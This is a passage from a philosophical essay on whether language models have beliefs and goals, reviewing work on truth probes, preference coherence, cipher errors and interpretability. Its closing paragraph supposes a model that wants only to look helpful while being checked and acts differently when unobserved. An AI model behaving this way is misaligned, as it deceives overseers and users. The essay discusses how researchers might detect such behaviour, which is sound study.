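In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world, because they have internal states that carry information about the world, affect what the models write and meet several other conditions from philosophical theories of representation. But nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have them.

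Some of the evidence comes from games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after it had played the responder, although the version based on GPT-4 did not change its offers. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They are language models connected to tools for editing and running programs, and they can divide a task into parts, write the code, test it and revise the plan when a test fails. Supposing that such an agent wants the program to work makes it much easier to predict that it will rerun a failed test after an edit.

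Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications. An agent's goal comes from the user, its sessions typically begin without memory of earlier ones, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first is a weak objection to the predictive test, since an accountant's goals at work also come from someone else and still predict what she does. The last is more serious, because a mixture of competing tendencies might not be well described by any single set of goals.

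They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in how someone asks a question can make a language model behave very differently. One reply is that each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. In the robot example, this would mean adding 10 bits to the description for a new goal every time. That is worthwhile for a coding session of several hundred steps, but not for two lines of chat. Another reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. This gives a shorter description, but it predicts little unless we can also say in advance what the model will treat as pleasing.

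### Four standards for a belief

It is hard to find out what a language model believes by the usual methods. An economist can offer someone a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and learn from the choice which she thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the dollar, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. They therefore suggest looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and set four standards for counting such a state as a belief:

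- **Accuracy:** the state should generally mark true sentences as true.
- **Coherence:** the verdicts should fit together. A model that marks "the shop is shut" as true should not also mark "the shop is open" as true.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state should do this job for different subjects, such as history and cookery.
- **Use:** the model should use the state in deciding what to write.

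A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if language models have no states that meet these standards, it probably isn't very useful to describe them as having beliefs. The standards rule out some probes that seem to detect beliefs. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a probe that other researchers had trained on the internal activity produced by affirmative sentences. It seemed to detect whether the model took a sentence to be true, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not picked up a general mark of truth.

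Later work found a clearer separation between the activity for true and false sentences in large models, and altering that activity could change how a model treated a sentence. Another study found two patterns of activity, one that tracked truth in general and one that also depended on whether the sentence was negated. Friedman and Duede conclude that there is no consensus on whether these models have beliefs. The evidence that such patterns are accurate and uniform is better than the evidence that the models use them.

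### Preferences and rewording

Desires raise a similar problem. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Coherence matters because it allows a short description. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs. If a model's choices were unrelated, we would have to list them all, but if they follow one scale of value, we can predict nearly every choice from a hundred numbers, one for each outcome.

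A coherent ranking of preferences would be a real pattern in the model's answers, but it might depend on how the researchers asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested models for cultural values and found that their apparent preferences varied greatly with question format. If rewording the questions changes the ranking, the numbers assigned to the model's preferences describe only its answers to one questionnaire, and researchers would have to calculate new ones for another. This doesn't refute the finding of coherence, since choices can be consistent under each wording and still differ between wordings.

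A model's ranking could stay the same after rewording because the model is predicting what a person with settled values would say. Language models learn from people who write consistently about what they value. The ranking would be better evidence of the model's goals if it also predicted what the model did when given a task.

### The best case for the text predictor

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues described a language model as a system trained to predict text, and reasoned that it should therefore do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Decoding a simple cipher is such a task, because the rule for replacing letters is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable.

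Someone who supposes that GPT-4 knows the cipher and wants to decode the message would not expect this gap. If half the messages were of each kind, she would see a 32% success rate and need about 0.90 bits per message to record whether GPT-4 succeeded. Knowing which answers are improbable would reduce this to about 0.78 bits. A rule that takes 20 bits to state would therefore save that many bits after about 160 messages.

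McCoy and colleagues later repeated some of these tests on o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. But o1 still did better on probable examples than on improbable ones, and needed less reasoning for them. The text-prediction account therefore remained useful, though there were fewer errors to explain. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are evidence of how a rival description can succeed, but they don't measure how often current systems fail.

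The two descriptions also predict different things. Saying that GPT-4 knows the cipher predicts which sentence, out of the billions someone might write, a correct answer will be, while saying that it is a text predictor helps predict when its answer will be wrong. The shortest account of its answers probably uses both, as a teacher may predict a pupil's work from what the pupil knows and his tendency to misread long questions.

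### Tests of goals in newer models

A model that fails to reach a goal may be unable to reach it or may not be pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these explanations by measuring a model's ability on parts of a task, then measuring how much of that ability it uses on the whole task. Most of the models tested fell short of what their abilities allowed, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Assuming that a model wants to complete a task therefore predicts its performance imperfectly, even after we account for its abilities.

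*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the robot example. A language model had to reach a target in grids of different sizes with different numbers of obstacles. Its performance held up when the researchers changed the grid without changing the task's difficulty, and when it had to achieve something else before it could reach the target. These results favour the goal description, which applies to the new grids without rewriting. But irrelevant features that looked like goals also affected the model's behaviour. A rival description, that the model is drawn to whatever looks like a target, would predict those lapses better.

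### Why animals are easier to interpret

Beliefs are harder to ascribe to a language model than to a dog. A dog that has buried a bone will dig in the same place whatever its owner's mood, and nobody can ask it to act as if the bone were elsewhere. A language model may change its answer to a plain question when the user adds a sentence about who is asking, and it will argue for a belief on request. When it says that the earth is flat, an observer first has to find out whether someone has asked it to play a part, and whether to ascribe the belief to the character or to the network.

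We also know a good deal about what animals are likely to want. Natural selection has given them needs, so a researcher can use food to find out which of two boxes a crow thinks is full. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models don't share our evolutionary history or have anything like our brains.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) doesn't think that changing answers rule out beliefs. Models answer many questions the same way however they are asked, and he thinks this suggests a belief, true or false. Where the answer depends on the prompt, he suggests treating the model like a person who is in between believing something and not believing it. For example, someone may sincerely say that all her colleagues are equally capable and yet always give the difficult work to the same two. Saying simply that she believes it, or that she doesn't,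 would predict her behavior badly, while a description that mentions the circumstances would be more accurate but longer.

### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to read a system's attitudes from its internal workings, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of what an AI system judges, wants and intends. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

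Such a log would have to identify more than the concepts that are active in the system. A network that represents an earthquake may be judging that one has happened, supposing so for the sake of argument, or aiming to cause one. Chalmers reviews four existing methods and finds that each provides only part of what a log needs:

- Researchers can locate and edit a stored fact. After they changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so the edit had not produced a robust belief.
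- Probes can test for particular propositions, but someone has to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. They also detect states that resemble beliefs more easily than goals.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the activity of the first in terms of millions of units, only a few of which are active at once. In one of Anthropic's models, researchers found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. This mostly identifies concepts, not whole propositions or attitudes towards them.
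- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text is already in sentences, but it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

Chalmers grants that describing a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than describing its attitudes. He defends ascribing attitudes because they give reasons that people can follow and capture generalisations that are hard to see in the algorithm. This is a good reply to the complaint that a rival description sometimes predicts better, but it is unavailable to anyone who thinks predictive accuracy is the only reason to ascribe attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he also allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have. A thought log recording these attitudes could help people predict a machine without establishing that it has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

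Friedman and Duede reply that reading a system's internals can't replace watching what it does in different situations. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for a purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, and reason from that, without believing it. Her acceptance, like a belief, guides what she does and has to fit with her other assumptions. To tell the two apart, we would have to see what she does when the stakes change, for example whether she would leave the client alone with her savings. Finding an internal state that marks "the client is innocent" as true doesn't show whether that state is a belief or an acceptance.

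They also draw on research into weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Neuroscientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produces signals that affect a small area. This observation led them to imitate the smaller signals, which revealed a filtering mechanism inside the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

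Chalmers can accept much of this, because the methods he describes already rely on behaviour. For example, researchers learned that the edited model's belief about the Eiffel Tower was fragile by asking it questions from another direction. The disagreement is mainly about how many situations researchers have to test, and Friedman and Duede are right that a few prompts are not enough to separate belief from acceptance. They also suggest that people can often decide whether to trust a model by studying its behaviour, without deciding whether it has beliefs.

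Observed behaviour may not always settle which description is better, however. Suppose one description says that a model wants to help its users, and another that it wants to look helpful while anyone is checking. Both predict the same answers in every test that the model recognises as a test. They differ about what it will do when nobody is checking, which is when its users most need a prediction. If researchers could find a state inside the model that tracks whether it is being tested, and could change its answers by altering that state, they would have a reason to prefer the second description before they saw the model act differently outside a test.
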